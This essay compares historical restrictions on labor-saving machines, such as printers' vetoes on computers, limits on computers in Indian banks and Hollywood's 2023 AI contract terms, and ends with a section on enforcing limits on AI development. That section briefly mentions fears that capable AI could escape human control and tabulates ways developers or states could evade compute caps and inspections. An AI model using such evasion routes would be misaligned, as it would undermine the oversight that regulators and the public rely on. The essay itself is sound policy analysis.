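The settlement let the publishers use the tape within strict limits. They could not lay off anyone because of it, and they had to share the savings with the union. The New York Post later tried for weeks to install a typesetting computer, but the union asked for half of the wages it would save. The paper's owner, Dorothy Schiff, gave up the computer instead, TIME's *Unions* reported.

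In the spring of 1965 the publishers gave the printers a veto over any new automation equipment, according to TIME's *Newspapers*. The Newspaper Guild, which represented reporters and office staff, went on strike at the Times that year for the same power. It won a promise that its members would keep jurisdiction over jobs connected with new machines. TIME reported that Theodore Kheel, the mediator, called the printers' veto "a confession of failure" by the publishers.

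By May 1967 only three of the seven big dailies that had stopped publishing in the 1962 strike were left. Several journalists from the closed papers blamed the printers, and the 1963 contract added $1,262,000 a year to the payroll of the Herald Tribune, which closed in 1966. But several of the papers were already weak, and television was taking their advertising and, during the strike, some of their readers. The Times and the Daily News survived with the same union. The strike probably hastened the closures. The effect of the veto itself is much harder to judge, because three of the four papers had stopped publishing separately within about a year of it.

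The union could keep computers out of New York composing rooms, but not out of the Los Angeles Times, which had no printers' union and rushed to buy them. New York's printers did not immediately lose their work, because local newspapers did not compete across the country as ribbon makers competed across Europe. But these sales gave manufacturers a market in which to improve the equipment. In 1973 Bertram Powers, the president of Big Six, disguised himself as an apprentice to get into a trade show and look at the new machines. A salesman told him they would make union printers irrelevant.

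### The 1974 agreement

Powers had proof in 1974, when the Daily News printers began a slowdown and managers were able to print two million copies a day without them. Helen Zalph, a printer there, recalled in a 1981 interview that members of other unions crossed the picket line and that some did the printers' work (History Matters, *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft*).

Powers nevertheless obtained an eleven-year contract with the News and the Times, dated July 29, 1974. It effectively guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 printers and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times, according to *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. The guarantee was for life, even after the contract expired. Each printer also got six months of paid "productivity leave," and those who agreed to retire got $2,500.

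In exchange, the newspapers could automate without limit, ignore seniority when assigning or retraining printers, and drop old work rules. They could not dismiss the printers with guaranteed jobs to save money, but they did not have to replace anyone who left. TIME's *The Press* reported that the members voted with white and black marbles and approved the contract by 1,009 to 41.

The publishers paid a surprising amount, given that the union had just failed to stop the News from publishing. One likely reason is that most of the printers were well into their careers. A publisher who waited for them to retire would eventually save nearly all of their wages and, in the meantime, avoid another 114-day strike. The Times may also have been less able than the News to publish without printers.

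The Times operated 160 Linotypes until July 2, 1978, almost four years after the agreement, and switched to computer typesetting the next day. By 1981, Zalph said, the Daily News had half as many printers as when it started using the new system, and they could do almost twice the work.

She also described how the computer had made the remaining rules impossible to enforce. Printers used to chase anyone from another union off the floor for touching a piece of metal type. Reporters now had their own screens, and although they were not supposed to proofread or correct stories in the system, printers could not see them do it. Like the rules on wheel-spun yarn in medieval cloth towns, the rule about who did the work had depended on the work being visible.

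The guarantee lasted longer. In 2012, 38 years after the vote, one printer it covered was still on the Times payroll. But the union could no longer bring younger printers into the composing rooms, and it had too few members to stop the presses. The ITU eventually merged into the much larger Communications Workers of America. Freeman thinks automation also allowed the News and the Post to attack their other unions two decades later, because managers could publish while most of the staff was on strike.

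Printers elsewhere made similar bargains. The Washington Post gave its printers a lifetime job guarantee in 1974, and about a fifth of those with regular positions took a buyout when the contract was signed, according to APWU (2003). The paper then offered new buyouts every two or three years.

At the Chicago Sun-Times, the lifetime job guarantee covered 96 printers at their full craft wage. From 1997 the company could move them to other jobs at the same wage, and it announced that it would transfer fifteen of them to door-to-door sales, perhaps hoping they would quit. The printers won an age-discrimination ruling against the paper, according to CWA's *Chicago Sun-Times Printers Win Age Bias Ruling*. Unless the contract also specifies the work, a lifetime job guarantee gives the employer a reason to make the job unpleasant.

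### The London Times shuts down

British publishers had hoped for a settlement like New York's. In the mid-1970s the national newspapers of London's Fleet Street and the leaders of their unions drew up Programme for Action, a plan that offered voluntary retirement, severance pay, better pensions and retraining so that the papers could introduce computers by agreement. Union members voted it down. In the London Review of Books article *Why Wapping*, a former planner at one of the papers recalled that the vote ended two years of his work on the new systems. Some publishers also planned to build a modern printing works together and fight the unions, but they could not cooperate well enough to do it.

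The Thomson Organisation, which owned The Times and The Sunday Times, then tried to force the change alone. A member told the Commons in November 1978 that unofficial stoppages had cost the company 7.7 million copies, a fifth of its output, in the first quarter of that year (Hansard, 1978). Thomson wanted to end the stoppages, cut staffing by 20 percent and bring in computer typesetting. It suspended publication on November 30.

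Computer typesetting was the hardest of the three. It let journalists and advertising clerks type directly into the system, so printers no longer had to retype their words. The National Graphical Association (NGA), the typesetters' union, had about 700 members at the papers. It refused to let government mediators consider the issue because its president thought nobody could arbitrate over a principle, according to The Press' *Thomson ponders sale of 'Times' as talks fail* (1979). The unions also prevented the company from printing The Times in Frankfurt.

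The company gave in after nearly a year. According to The Spectator's *Over the top* (1979), Thomson lost £30 million, about seventeen times the papers' profit in their best year. It got promises of uninterrupted production and a staffing cut of 16 to 18 percent, and departing workers received nearly £20,000 on average. The parties put off the question of direct typing for a year.

The Spectator favored the publishers, but it admitted that the unions had won. It thought Thomson should have fought over the stoppages, where the company was clearly in the right, and left staffing and computers for another time. Rival papers had also hired the idle printers and taken Thomson's readers and advertisers, so many of the people Thomson was trying to starve out had other work.

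### Wapping

Thomson sold the papers to Rupert Murdoch, whose company, News International, already owned The Sun and the News of the World. In 1985 Murdoch was equipping a printing plant at Wapping, two miles from Fleet Street, supposedly for a new paper called The London Post.

Until then, the NGA and the other big print union, SOGAT, had decided who filled vacancies at News International, how many people worked a shift and who could do which task. That autumn the company demanded that they give up the closed shop, strikes and any say over staffing or new technology. Officials of the local union branches, called chapels, nicknamed the demands "the serfs' charter." The unions offered more flexibility, but in January 1986 News International gave notice that it would end all its agreements with them.

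Union members voted to strike, by 3,534 to 52 in SOGAT and 843 to 117 in the NGA. They walked out on January 24, and the company dismissed all 5,500 of them the next day. Its lawyers had advised that "the cheapest way" to get rid of the workforce "would be to dismiss employees while participating in a strike." A 1982 law allowed the company to avoid redundancy payments if it dismissed every striker.

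The plant already had operators from outside the printing trade, who had been trained in secret with help from the electricians' union. A road haulage company delivered the papers so that railway workers could not block them. TUC's *The Wapping Dispute* reports that 670 printers there did the work of 6,800 in Fleet Street. This 90 percent cut is close to the labor saving at the best container terminals, though some of the Fleet Street jobs had existed only because the unions insisted on them.

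Thousands of people picketed the plant, and police made 1,262 arrests. SOGAT asked its members at newspaper wholesalers to refuse to handle Murdoch's papers, a boycott that was now unlawful because those members worked for other companies. On February 10, 1986, the High Court fined the union £25,000 and seized all its assets. SOGAT's executive voted 23 to 9 to end the dispute on February 5, 1987, and the NGA followed the next day.

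Many historians think the unions could not have won, given the law and the technology. Blissett, in *Fatally Divided*, thinks they lost partly because their leaders disliked and distrusted one another. He interviewed union officials over many years, and they generally agreed that their best chance came in September 1985, when somebody smuggled a trial copy of The Sun out of the Wapping plant, which could not yet replace Fleet Street. Murdoch was deep in debt from buying American television stations, and Andrew Neil, who edited The Sunday Times, later agreed that Murdoch could not have survived a strike for long. But the members of one SOGAT branch at the company voted against a 24-hour stoppage by 520 to 306, and the rest did not walk out either.

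Blissett's interviewees had reasons to blame each other, and he had been a union officer himself. His account of the timing is still persuasive because it agrees with the recollections of Murdoch's own editor. A strike in September might have won the unions better terms at Wapping, but it probably would not have saved most of the jobs, since Murdoch's rivals would have wanted the same machines.

### A buyout and a defeat

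Printers in New York and London both delayed computer typesetting by about a decade but eventually lost nearly all of the work. The New York printers kept their wages until they chose to leave. In London, thousands of people lost their jobs in one day, including clerks and press workers whose tasks the computer had not replaced.

The two unions had different amounts of warning. Powers saw the News publish without his members and settled within weeks, while the Times still used Linotypes and had something to gain from an agreement. London's printers had just beaten Thomson. Blissett reports that the victory made the chapels more confident in negotiations, although it had only postponed the use of computers. By the time Murdoch made his demands, he could print without them, so he did not need to offer anything for their consent.

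British law also made the strike much riskier than striking had been in 1979. London's unions could probably have got a buyout in the 1970s, but that is less certain for 1985. *Why Wapping* names West Germany and the Netherlands as countries where publishers and printers agreed on the change. The Dutch spread it over several years and retrained many of the people affected.

The New York bargain also has critics. It protected 1,785 people but closed the trade to those who would have followed them, who had no vote on it. The West Coast dockworkers' sale of their work rules had largely the same effect.

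### Computers in Indian banks

India's white-collar unions resisted computers for longer. In the 1960s, the state-owned Life Insurance Corporation planned to install them, and its employees' association organized against the plan. In Calcutta, members kept watch over Ilaco House to keep out the computer intended for the building.

Indian banks had hardly any machines for unions to dispute. The Reserve Bank of India's *Report of the Committee on Mechanisation in Banking Industry* (1984) stated that the industry had stayed "completely insulated from mechanisation." Only the State Bank of India had used even simple mechanical aids on a large scale.

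The government nationalized fourteen large banks in 1969 and told them to open branches in places that had none. The number of bank branches rose from about 9,000 in 1969 to 45,700 in 1983, and the number of bank employees rose from 220,000 in 1969 to 594,000 in 1980. Computers would therefore have threatened future hiring more than existing jobs.

The paperwork grew even faster. A branch had to file about 1,300 statistical returns a year. More than a third of branches were seriously late in balancing their books, and they could not fill in the returns properly until they had done so. The Reserve Bank sometimes waited four to six months for the final version of a weekly return it used to check whether banks were obeying the law. Another committee had already concluded that computers were the only solution.

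The Reserve Bank appointed its committee in July 1983. That September, while the committee was meeting, the Indian Banks' Association, which represented the employers, signed an agreement on computers with the All India Bank Employees' Association. The committee took the agreement's provisions into account as it drew up its program, so the union in effect helped set the limits of national policy.

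Further settlements in 1987 and 1993 let the banks use more machines. Branches usually used advanced ledger posting machines, small computers that updated customers' accounts. By March 1, 1993, the banks had installed 6,249 of them in 2,303 branches, according to Reserve Bank of India (1993). That number of branches equals about 5 percent of the 1983 total. Most Indian bank branches still kept their books by hand nearly ten years after the first agreement.

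The unions were probably not the only cause. The 1984 committee worried about a shortage of trained staff and poor infrastructure. Many of the newer branches were also in small rural places with little business, and might not have been worth computerizing even if their staff had asked for it.

India's established banks faced new competition after the government began opening the financial sector in the early 1990s. The first of a new group of private banks opened in 1994. These banks started with computers and had no old staff or agreements to work around. A Reserve Bank of India report that year warned that the established banks could no longer neglect better technology. The employees' association could negotiate with every bank in the employers' association, but customers could now take their money to a bank outside it. Later in the decade, the Central Vigilance Commission, an anti-corruption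 body, told the state-owned banks to computerize 70 percent of their business by the start of 2001 because it thought computers would make fraud easier to detect.

### Writers, actors and AI

The Writers Guild of America and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike against the Hollywood studios in 2023, the writers for 148 days and the actors for 118. Pay was the largest issue in both strikes. The new contracts also had the first detailed terms on generative AI, but neither banned it.

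| | Writers, 2023 | Actors, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Requiring a writer to use AI; treating AI text as a writer's work | Using digital copies of extras to fill the required number of human extras |
| Needs consent | A writer's own use of AI, which the studio must approve | Making or using a recognizable digital copy of a performer, with some exceptions |
| Needs disclosure | Any AI-generated material the studio gives a writer | A scan of the performer; a wholly artificial performer who takes a human's role |
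| Needs payment | Full rate for a writer who starts from AI text | Pay for the days a copied performer would have worked |
| AI training | Not forbidden; the union reserved the right to object | Not forbidden |

The writers' terms deal mostly with money and credit. Studios usually pay less for rewriting a script than for writing one, so without the contract a studio could have generated a bad script with AI and hired a writer to "rewrite" it at the lower rate. Under the 2023 terms, the AI text did not count as an earlier draft, so the writer got the full fee and the credit. Studios could still generate scripts with AI, but they had less to gain from it.

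The same contract set a minimum number of writers for most television series, from three to six depending on the number of episodes. This rule may protect more jobs than the AI clauses do. If AI let two people write a season of thirteen episodes, the studio would normally still have to employ six.

The actors' contract distinguished between digital copies of a performer made with the performer's help, such as through a body scan on set, and copies made from existing footage. A studio needed consent for both and had to describe the intended use. For the first kind, the studio paid the performer for the days the work would have taken in person. For the second, the performer or their representative negotiated a fee, and the contract set no minimum.

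These rules best protect famous actors, whose faces are valuable and who can refuse. They do less for little-known actors, who may fear losing the part if they refuse. They do almost nothing for actors whose roles go to an artificial performer that doesn't resemble any particular person. In that case, the studio only had to notify the union and bargain over payment. When a company presented an artificial actress called Tilly Norwood in September 2025, SAG-AFTRA condemned the project and reminded producers of that duty, but had no ban to cite.

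Consent can also fail to protect other performers. In May 2025 the union filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board over an AI version of Darth Vader's voice in the video game Fortnite, which came under a separate contract. The family of James Earl Jones, who originally voiced the character, had agreed to the copy. The union complained that the company had replaced work its members could have done without first bargaining over it. Indian banks and New York newspapers had to settle that question with a union before installing a machine, but under individual consent, one person's agreement can lead to someone else losing a job.

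The Writers Guild recorded its position that training AI on writers' scripts might violate their contract or other law, but postponed the argument. In December 2024 it urged the studios to sue technology companies for using their films and shows without permission. In June 2025 Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney for infringing the studios' own copyrights. Writers usually sign the copyright in their scripts over to the studio, so a victory for the studios would not necessarily bring writers any money or control.

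The unions could not have used these contracts to stop the training of AI models, because most of the companies building the models were not parties to them and could train on material from anywhere. The contracts restricted what a studio did with AI on its own productions. The 2023 writers' contract was due to expire on May 1, 2026, and the actors' on June 30, less than three years after the strikes, whereas New York's printers had signed an eleven-year contract.

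## Why some restrictions lasted longer than others

New York's newspaper publishers paid to end the printers' veto on computers after nine years, while New Jersey has banned self-service gasoline for 77. The table compares seventeen restrictions with at least rough dates. Its figures for time in force are estimates that depend on when people began to use the machine openly or officials began to grant exceptions.

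| Restriction | Start | End | Life on paper | Estimated life in force | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden's ban on wool cards | 1363 | Late 1500s | Over 200 years | Unknown, probably long | Cloth industry collapsed |
| Brussels' ban on wool cards for fine cloth | 1365 | 1467 | 102 years | Unknown, probably long | Town lifted it |
| England's Gig Mills Act | 1551 | 1809 | 258 years | At most about 150 years | Parliament repealed it |
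| Dutch limits on ribbon looms | 1623 | Loosened 1661 | At least 38 years | Unknown | No known repeal |
| Holy Roman Empire's ribbon loom ban | 1685 | 1806 at the latest | At most 121 years | At most 64 years in Prussia | Member states abandoned it |
| Saxony's ribbon loom ban | 1720 | 1765 | Almost 45 years | Up to 45 years in guild workshops | State repealed it |
| Arkansas freight crew law | 1907 | After 1968 | At least 61 years | At least 61 years | State repealed it |
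| Germany's cigar machine ban | 1933 | 1952 or later | At least 19 years | At least 19 years, with permits | Unknown |
| U.S. industry codes limiting machines | 1933 | 1935 | Under 2 years | Under 2 years | Supreme Court |
| Firemen on diesel locomotives (union agreement) | 1937 | 1963 | 26 years | 26 years | Arbitration ordered by Congress |
| New Jersey's self-service gas ban | 1949 | Still law | 77 years so far | 77 years so far | |
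| India's cloth reserved for hand looms | 1950 | Still law | 76 years so far | Unknown | |
| Oregon's self-service gas ban | 1951 | 2023 | 72 years | 64 years, until rural exceptions | Legislature ended it |
| New York printers' veto (union agreement) | 1965 | 1974 | 9 years | 9 years | Buyout |
| India's product list for small firms | 1967 | 2015 | 48 years | About 35 years for most products | Government removed products in stages |
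| Dockworkers' Rules on Containers (union agreement) | 1968 | About 1988 | About 20 years | At most 6 years | Federal shipping regulator |
| Limits on computers in Indian banks (union agreement) | 1983 | 1990s | Unknown | About 10 years | New competitors and government pressure |

Seven of the seventeen restrictions were law for more than sixty years, and the emperor's ribbon loom ban may have been an eighth. However, the time a restriction remained law is a poor guide to how long it had much effect. The Gig Mills Act lasted longest, but manufacturers in the west of England were using gig mills by the early eighteenth century, so it had little effect for roughly its last hundred years.

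The union agreements ended sooner than most of the laws. The longest-lasting agreement, on diesel firemen, ran for 26 years. An employer can usually reopen a contract every few years, whereas a law remains until someone repeals it. All three state laws that required a human worker lasted more than sixty years and were effective for most of that time. The seventeen cases are not a random sample, so they cannot prove a general rule, though they can show where an explanation fails.

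### Profit and the cost of a fight

Desmet and Parente (2013), in *Resistance to Technology Adoption*, explain guild resistance by comparing two sums of money. Let P be the profit a firm would make from a new machine after paying to install it. Let C be the cost of defeating the workers who oppose it, which might include guards, lobbying, severance pay or a move to the countryside. Workers organize and block the machine when

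0 < P < C

Suppose a machine saves £1 on each roll of cloth, costs £10,000 to install, and would cost another £20,000 to introduce over the guild's opposition. In a small market, where a firm sells 5,000 rolls over the life of the machine, the firm would lose £5,000 by installing it, so no firm wants the machine and the workers have nothing to organize against. In a medium market of 20,000 rolls, the firm would gain £10,000, which is too little to pay for the fight, so the guild wins. In a large market of 40,000 rolls, the firm would gain £30,000, enough to defeat the guild and still profit.

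In the model, firms also grow with the market, because a larger population supports more kinds of goods and buyers with more alternatives react more strongly to prices. The price sensitivity of demand is σ − (σ − 1)/V, where V is the number of goods and σ measures how readily buyers switch between them. With Desmet and Parente's value of 2.8 for σ, a firm can charge about 2.1 times its unit cost when there are two goods, but only 1.6 times when there are ten. With the lower markup, a firm has to sell more to cover its overheads, and its workforce is about 38 percent larger. A larger firm can spread the price of a machine over more output.

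Desmet and Parente tested the theory with a database of 1,385 Italian guilds in 55 cities from the fourteenth to the nineteenth century. Until the mid-eighteenth century, cities without guilds had about 10,000 people on average, and cities with guilds had slightly more than 35,000. By 1825 the cities without guilds were the larger group. The probability of having a guild rose with a city's size and then fell, as the theory predicts.

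The evidence for the falling part of this curve is weaker. One of their main estimates implies that a city was most likely to have a guild at about 58,000 inhabitants, and few Italian cities were larger than that. When they compared cities only with others in the same state, the fall was statistically significant in only some versions of the test. They also had population figures for only seven dates and had to fill in the years between.

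Governments abolished 90 percent of the guilds whose cause of disappearance is on record. Desmet and Parente argue that governments could do this only because the guilds had already weakened. But in Padua, 32 of the 46 guilds disappeared between 1805 and 1807, as Napoleon was taking over the region, and conquest may explain that better than market size. The database also does not record whether a guild ever blocked a machine.

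According to a 1541 census of Oudenaarde, a Flemish town, masters in trades that sold locally, such as baking and tailoring, employed one or two apprentices. Tapestry makers, who exported, employed about thirty apprentices and journeymen on average. This suggests that guild rules were looser where the market was large, although making a tapestry also takes more people than baking bread.

The inequality fits the union agreements quite well, but mostly because C changed. C fell for New York's publishers once the Daily News could print without its printers, and Rupert Murdoch lowered it in London with the Wapping plant. The newspaper market had not suddenly grown in either city.

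In the model, workers who are going to lose never organize, because they foresee the outcome. Real workers and employers often guessed wrong. Thomson spent £30 million on a shutdown that failed, and the British government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, according to VoxEU.

### Competition between towns

A growing market may not be enough to end resistance if a guild covers a whole trade in its town. Suppose an isolated town spends £10,000 a year on ribbons and all of it goes to the weavers. Faster looms would make ribbons cheaper, but if the townspeople still spend £10,000, that money must also pay for the looms and the new unskilled workers. What remains can't give every old weaver the same income as before, however large the town becomes. If the town can also sell to its neighbors, it can take their customers and use the extra money to compensate its own weavers.

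Desmet, Greif and Parente (2018), in *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions*, build their theory on this difference. The theory depends on the assumption that people spend a fixed share of their income on each good. If people had spent more on ribbons overall when ribbons became cheaper, an isolated town might have been able to compensate its weavers. Desmet and colleagues argue that even then, competition between towns would do more to end resistance than a larger home market.

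One measure of competition between cities is how far traders from the average English city had to go to find as many customers elsewhere as they had at home. The distance fell from 93 kilometers in 1400 to 44 in 1700 and 21 in 1800. Over the eighteenth century, the number of people living in other cities within 20 kilometers, about as far as a trader could go and return in a day, rose from 1,300 to 73,800.

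Desmet and colleagues then compared 38 English counties around 1700, 1750 and 1800, using records of 4,212 patents. Counties whose cities faced more competition from other cities had more patents. After controlling for competition, they found no such link for market size. However, the records list where a machine was invented, and workers in that county could still have refused to use it.

In 1604 Leiden's government refused the guilds' request to ban a new ribbon loom because it feared the industry would move to Delft, where guilds were weaker. Leiden did ban the loom in about 1621, and the States General restricted it throughout the Dutch Republic in 1623. Leiden may have been more willing to act once it expected its neighbors to face limits too. According to the historian Adrian Randall, shearmen in Wiltshire and Somerset, in the west of England, eventually stopped resisting the gig mill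 because they were losing business to Gloucestershire.

Desmet and colleagues also fitted their model to England between 1400 and 1600, with guilds starting to block machines on a large scale at the end of that period. After they added the later growth of cities and the falling distances between them, the model predicted that resistance would end when the average city reached 2.8 times its 1400 size, which they date to 1822. This fits the record well, since Parliament repealed the Gig Mills Act in 1809 and abolished the remaining guild privileges in 1835. In the model, if transport costs had stayed at their 1400 level, resistance would have ended only when the average city reached about 65,000 people, instead of 32,000.

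The exact year, 1822, is less certain because it comes from drawing a smooth curve between 1800 and 1850. That curve starts after the average English city in the data had shrunk from 28,000 people in 1750 to 21,200 in 1800, probably because many small towns had just grown past the 5,000 people needed to count as a city.

The other test of the model is China, where eighteenth-century cities were about as large as England's but farther apart. Even in 1893, one had to go 53 kilometers from the average Chinese city to find other cities whose combined population matched its own. The model predicts that Chinese guilds would stop resisting machines when the average city had about 38,000 people. The average was about 31,000 in 1893, and the craft guilds survived into the twentieth century.

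The model was less accurate about when those guilds would form. It predicted they would appear before 1700, but most appeared after 1850. Desmet and colleagues explain that there was little to resist until Western machines arrived in the 1840s. This is reasonable, but in their calculation for England they assume that the modern technology was already available in 1400.

Competition helps explain why several restrictions in the table ended. Saxony repealed its ribbon loom ban after neighboring states had dropped theirs, and India's established banks had to compete with new private banks that used computers from the start. Weak competition also helps explain why rules on gas pumps last so long, since hardly anyone will drive far to save 15 cents a gallon. Competition doesn't explain as well why India's handloom reservation has lasted 76 years, since the reservation doesn't cover cloth woven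 on power looms abroad.

### What the ruler had to gain

Neither model includes a ruler who makes decisions. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, as Desmet and Parente summarize his work, argues that guilds lost their power when the political establishment stopped supporting them. Enlightenment thinkers had by then persuaded people that a new method could make society richer overall. *The Past and Future of Work* (Schneider and Vipond, 2023) cites the economist Carl Benedikt Frey's point that fear of displacement often created political barriers to machines before modern economic growth. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Nations Fail* that rulers often block new technology because the changes it brings could cause them to lose power.

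One explanation is that rulers allowed a machine when the taxes and exports they expected from it outweighed their fear of unrest or newly rich rivals. Basel's merchants seem to have understood this in 1670, when they proposed a tax on the ribbons they wanted to export. Frederick II of Prussia wanted the ribbon loom in 1749 because his subjects were buying Swiss and Dutch ribbons.

In 1876, investors planned a steam cotton mill in Shanghai, and the cotton cloth guild resolved that nobody should buy machine-made cloth. Officials refused to support the mill because they feared riots, according to a British report that Desmet and colleagues quote.

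Public relief could affect how strongly people resisted machines. Vickers and Ziebarth note that England's Poor Law, designed for bad harvests, later supported workers who lost their jobs to machines. Desmet and colleagues argue that this made the English less likely to resist them. China's state granaries existed to hold down food prices, and its family trusts helped only their own relatives. But English relief could also make taxpayers hostile to machines, because parishes raised the money locally.

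Anyone can find a motive for a ruler's decision after the fact, which weakens this explanation. The explanation is more convincing where the ruler's interest changed before the rule did, as in Prussia. It fails for the German cigar law, which outlasted both the unemployment and the government that led to it.

Mokyr's emphasis on ideas is also hard to reconcile with the later cases. Germany, New Jersey and India all adopted restrictions long after the Enlightenment, by which time most educated people knew the argument that machines create wealth. Desmet and Parente can explain the German law more easily, since a depression reduces sales, and therefore the profit from a new machine, and leaves displaced workers with fewer other jobs.

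### Differences in the rules themselves

Leakage most weakened restrictions on goods that were light and easy to trade. To limit this, Austrian guilds in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries tried to establish a *Bannmeile*, a ring around the city in which craftsmen could not produce anything. The American dockworkers' fifty-mile rule on packing containers was similar. Leakage is much lower for restrictions on services that have to be used on site, such as filling a gas tank or unloading a ship at a particular port.

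Some rules are also far easier to check than others. Medieval officials could see poor yarn in the finished cloth, and train crews could count their own members. But India's inspectors have to visit workshops, and New York's printers could not see who had corrected a story on a computer.

Precise wording makes a rule easier for inspectors to enforce, but also easier to avoid. India's reservation may not cover a slightly different cloth, and the Gig Mills Act did not cover the shearing frame. A rule that sets the number of workers does not have this problem, so the Arkansas crew law still applied when railroads switched from steam to diesel.

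Paying displaced workers can end a restriction without conflict, as it did for New York's printers and the West Coast dockworkers. Workers who are offered no payment have more reason to defend the restriction.

A buyout also weakens the group that might defend what remains of a restriction. The New York printers' union shrank as the men with guaranteed jobs retired, whereas a staffing law requires the owner to replace each worker who leaves. The people who benefit from India's handloom rule and New Jersey's gas ban are numerous enough to matter in elections, whether or not they are organized.

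Finally, it matters whether a rule bans the machine or only stops the owner from saving on labor. A staffing rule leaves the owner the machine's other savings, such as a diesel locomotive's lower fuel use, so the owner has less to gain from defeating it. In Desmet and Parente's terms, the prize P is smaller, so C is more likely to exceed it. This probably helps explain why the three state staffing laws lasted so long.

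### Cases that do not fit

Leiden's ban on wool cards lasted more than two centuries, although the theory of competition between towns predicts an early repeal in a town that exported its cloth and had many competitors. The best explanation is that the ban was good for business, because buyers paid for fine cloth and carded wool would have lowered its quality. This does not explain why Brussels, which also sold fine cloth, lifted its ban after 102 years.

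The dockworkers' contracts are harder to explain. The two American unions faced the same machines from similarly strong positions, yet only the East Coast contract forbids fully automated terminals. Money may explain part of the difference, since the West Coast union had been well paid for accepting machines. The preferences of particular leaders and members, which a theory of guild profits leaves out, probably explain some of the rest.

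Germany's cigar workers had no independent union after 1933, so pressure from organized workers cannot explain why the ban on cigar-making machines survived. Small manufacturers may have wanted the ban, since most of those in one producers' association took state money to close once it ended.

Some machines stayed rare even without a ban, such as English sawmills before the 1820s and threshing machines after the riots of 1830.

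### Small numbers, survival and hindsight

The six factors are leakage, visibility, precise wording, compensation, organization, and the choice between a ban and a staffing rule. If each is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations and only seventeen restrictions to test them on. Somebody who looked long enough could find a factor to explain any row of the table. The rows are also not independent. German rulers adopted and dropped the ribbon loom ban partly because others had done so, and Oregon banned self-service gasoline two years after New Jersey.

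The table probably overrepresents long-lasting restrictions. It leaves out Cologne's ban of 1676 and several other town ordinances because their end dates are unknown, and some of these may have lasted only a few years. A rule that survives for seventy years also has more chances to appear in a court case or a historian's notes than one that a council abandons after two. New Jersey's and India's restrictions are still in force, so they will last longer than the table shows.

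The people who made these rules did not know how the machines would turn out. Schneider and Vipond suggest that even an economist in 1750 with excellent data and modern statistical methods would have failed to predict the next hundred years of change. They still think history is useful, because a machine's full effects on workers can take decades to appear, but only if the changes being compared are of similar size. A sixteen-ribbon loom and a self-service gas pump are very different changes, even if both replaced a worker.

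Desmet and colleagues also knew roughly when English guilds had declined before they built a model that dated the decline to 1822. This doesn't make the model wrong, but forecasting when India will end its handloom reservation, or when New Jersey will end its ban on self-service gasoline, would be a harder test.

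## What the record suggests about enforcing limits on AI development

Almost all the historical restrictions on labor-saving machines were use limits, which restrict where people may apply a technology, rather than development limits, which restrict the creation of more capable versions. New York's printers could keep a computer out of a newspaper's composing room, but they could not stop engineers elsewhere from building a better one. The closest old example of a development limit is the order that Toruń supposedly gave its craftsmen in 1523 not to devise anything new, and nobody knows whether the town enforced it. Britain's Parliament banned machinery exports to slow the spread of machines, not their improvement.

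The AI terms in Hollywood's contracts and the rules on driverless trucks also limit how AI is used. Proposals to limit its development come mostly from people who fear that a more capable system could escape human control or help somebody make a biological weapon, and rules for film sets or highways would do little to prevent either.

### Caps, licenses and a halt

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a cap on compute, the specialized chips and processing used to train and run AI systems. States would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute. Owners would have to move every large group of AI chips into monitored data centers, and officials would track new chips from the factory to make sure they went nowhere else. Governments would also restrict research that could weaken the cap and let one another check their compliance. People could keep using existing models.

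The plan targets training because it needs far more hardware than use does. A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it. Also, once a dangerous model exists, its developer has no known way to prove to inspectors that every copy has been deleted, because ordinary training scatters copies across many chips.

A cap on AI computing needs a numerical limit and a list of the chips it covers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that an agreement can measure either the total calculations in a training run or the speed of the chips. The study covers specialized AI chips and leaves open whether someone could use gaming chips or ordinary processors to break an agreement.

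A license would apply at a later stage. In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for mandatory testing of models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic released a legislative proposal on testing with the essay, and Amodei promised substantial financial backing for the proposal. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance.

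California's rule for driverless trucks is similar, since the manufacturer must produce evidence before it can operate commercially. But an AI model that fails its tests is harder to keep out of use than a truck, because somebody may already have copied the file.

The strictest proposal is an international halt, which would set the cap low enough to stop further progress. The table shows what inspectors would need to check under each rule. Most of the methods and loopholes come from Barnett.

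| Rule | What inspectors would check | How a developer or state could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Where the AI chips are, and whether they are training a model or running one | Hidden chips; training spread over many small sites; methods that need less compute |
| License based on testing | Whether the model has dangerous abilities | Training or using a model without telling the government; tests that miss an ability |
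| Restrictions on research | What researchers are working on, through regular interviews | Moving to another country; secret state programs; using AI to do the research |
| International halt | All of the above, in rival countries as well | Stockpiling chips beforehand; closing military sites to inspectors |

### Finding a data center and seeing what it does

Inspectors enforcing a cap on AI computing power would at first have an easier job than inspectors in the textile trades. Ribbon looms stood in village houses all over the Basel countryside, and India has millions of power looms. By contrast, most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, and a small number of factories make virtually all the most advanced chips. Barnett adds that these factories rely on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Satellite images,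 power connections and sales records can help officials find undeclared data centers. Future chips could also be designed to work only if they securely report their location.

Knowing where the chips are does not tell an inspector what they are being used for, however, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. Inspectors need equipment that can tell the two apart without exposing the owner's secrets, and that can withstand tampering by a government. Existing methods are mostly prototypes and demonstrations. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the engineers working on such technology as a small group.

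If rival states did not trust the equipment, they could switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it, which would be easy. But they would also lose the use of the models they already had.

Research is even harder to inspect because a new method may exist only in somebody's head or notes. Fairly few people can advance the most capable systems, so a government might have trouble recruiting them secretly. That obstacle would shrink if AI systems took over much of the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also acknowledges that publishing work on verification could help people evade it.

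### A limit that goes out of date

A compute cap can be worded very precisely, but it would go out of date much faster than the Gig Mills Act did, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Barnett reports estimates of the yearly reduction ranging from threefold to sixtyfold.

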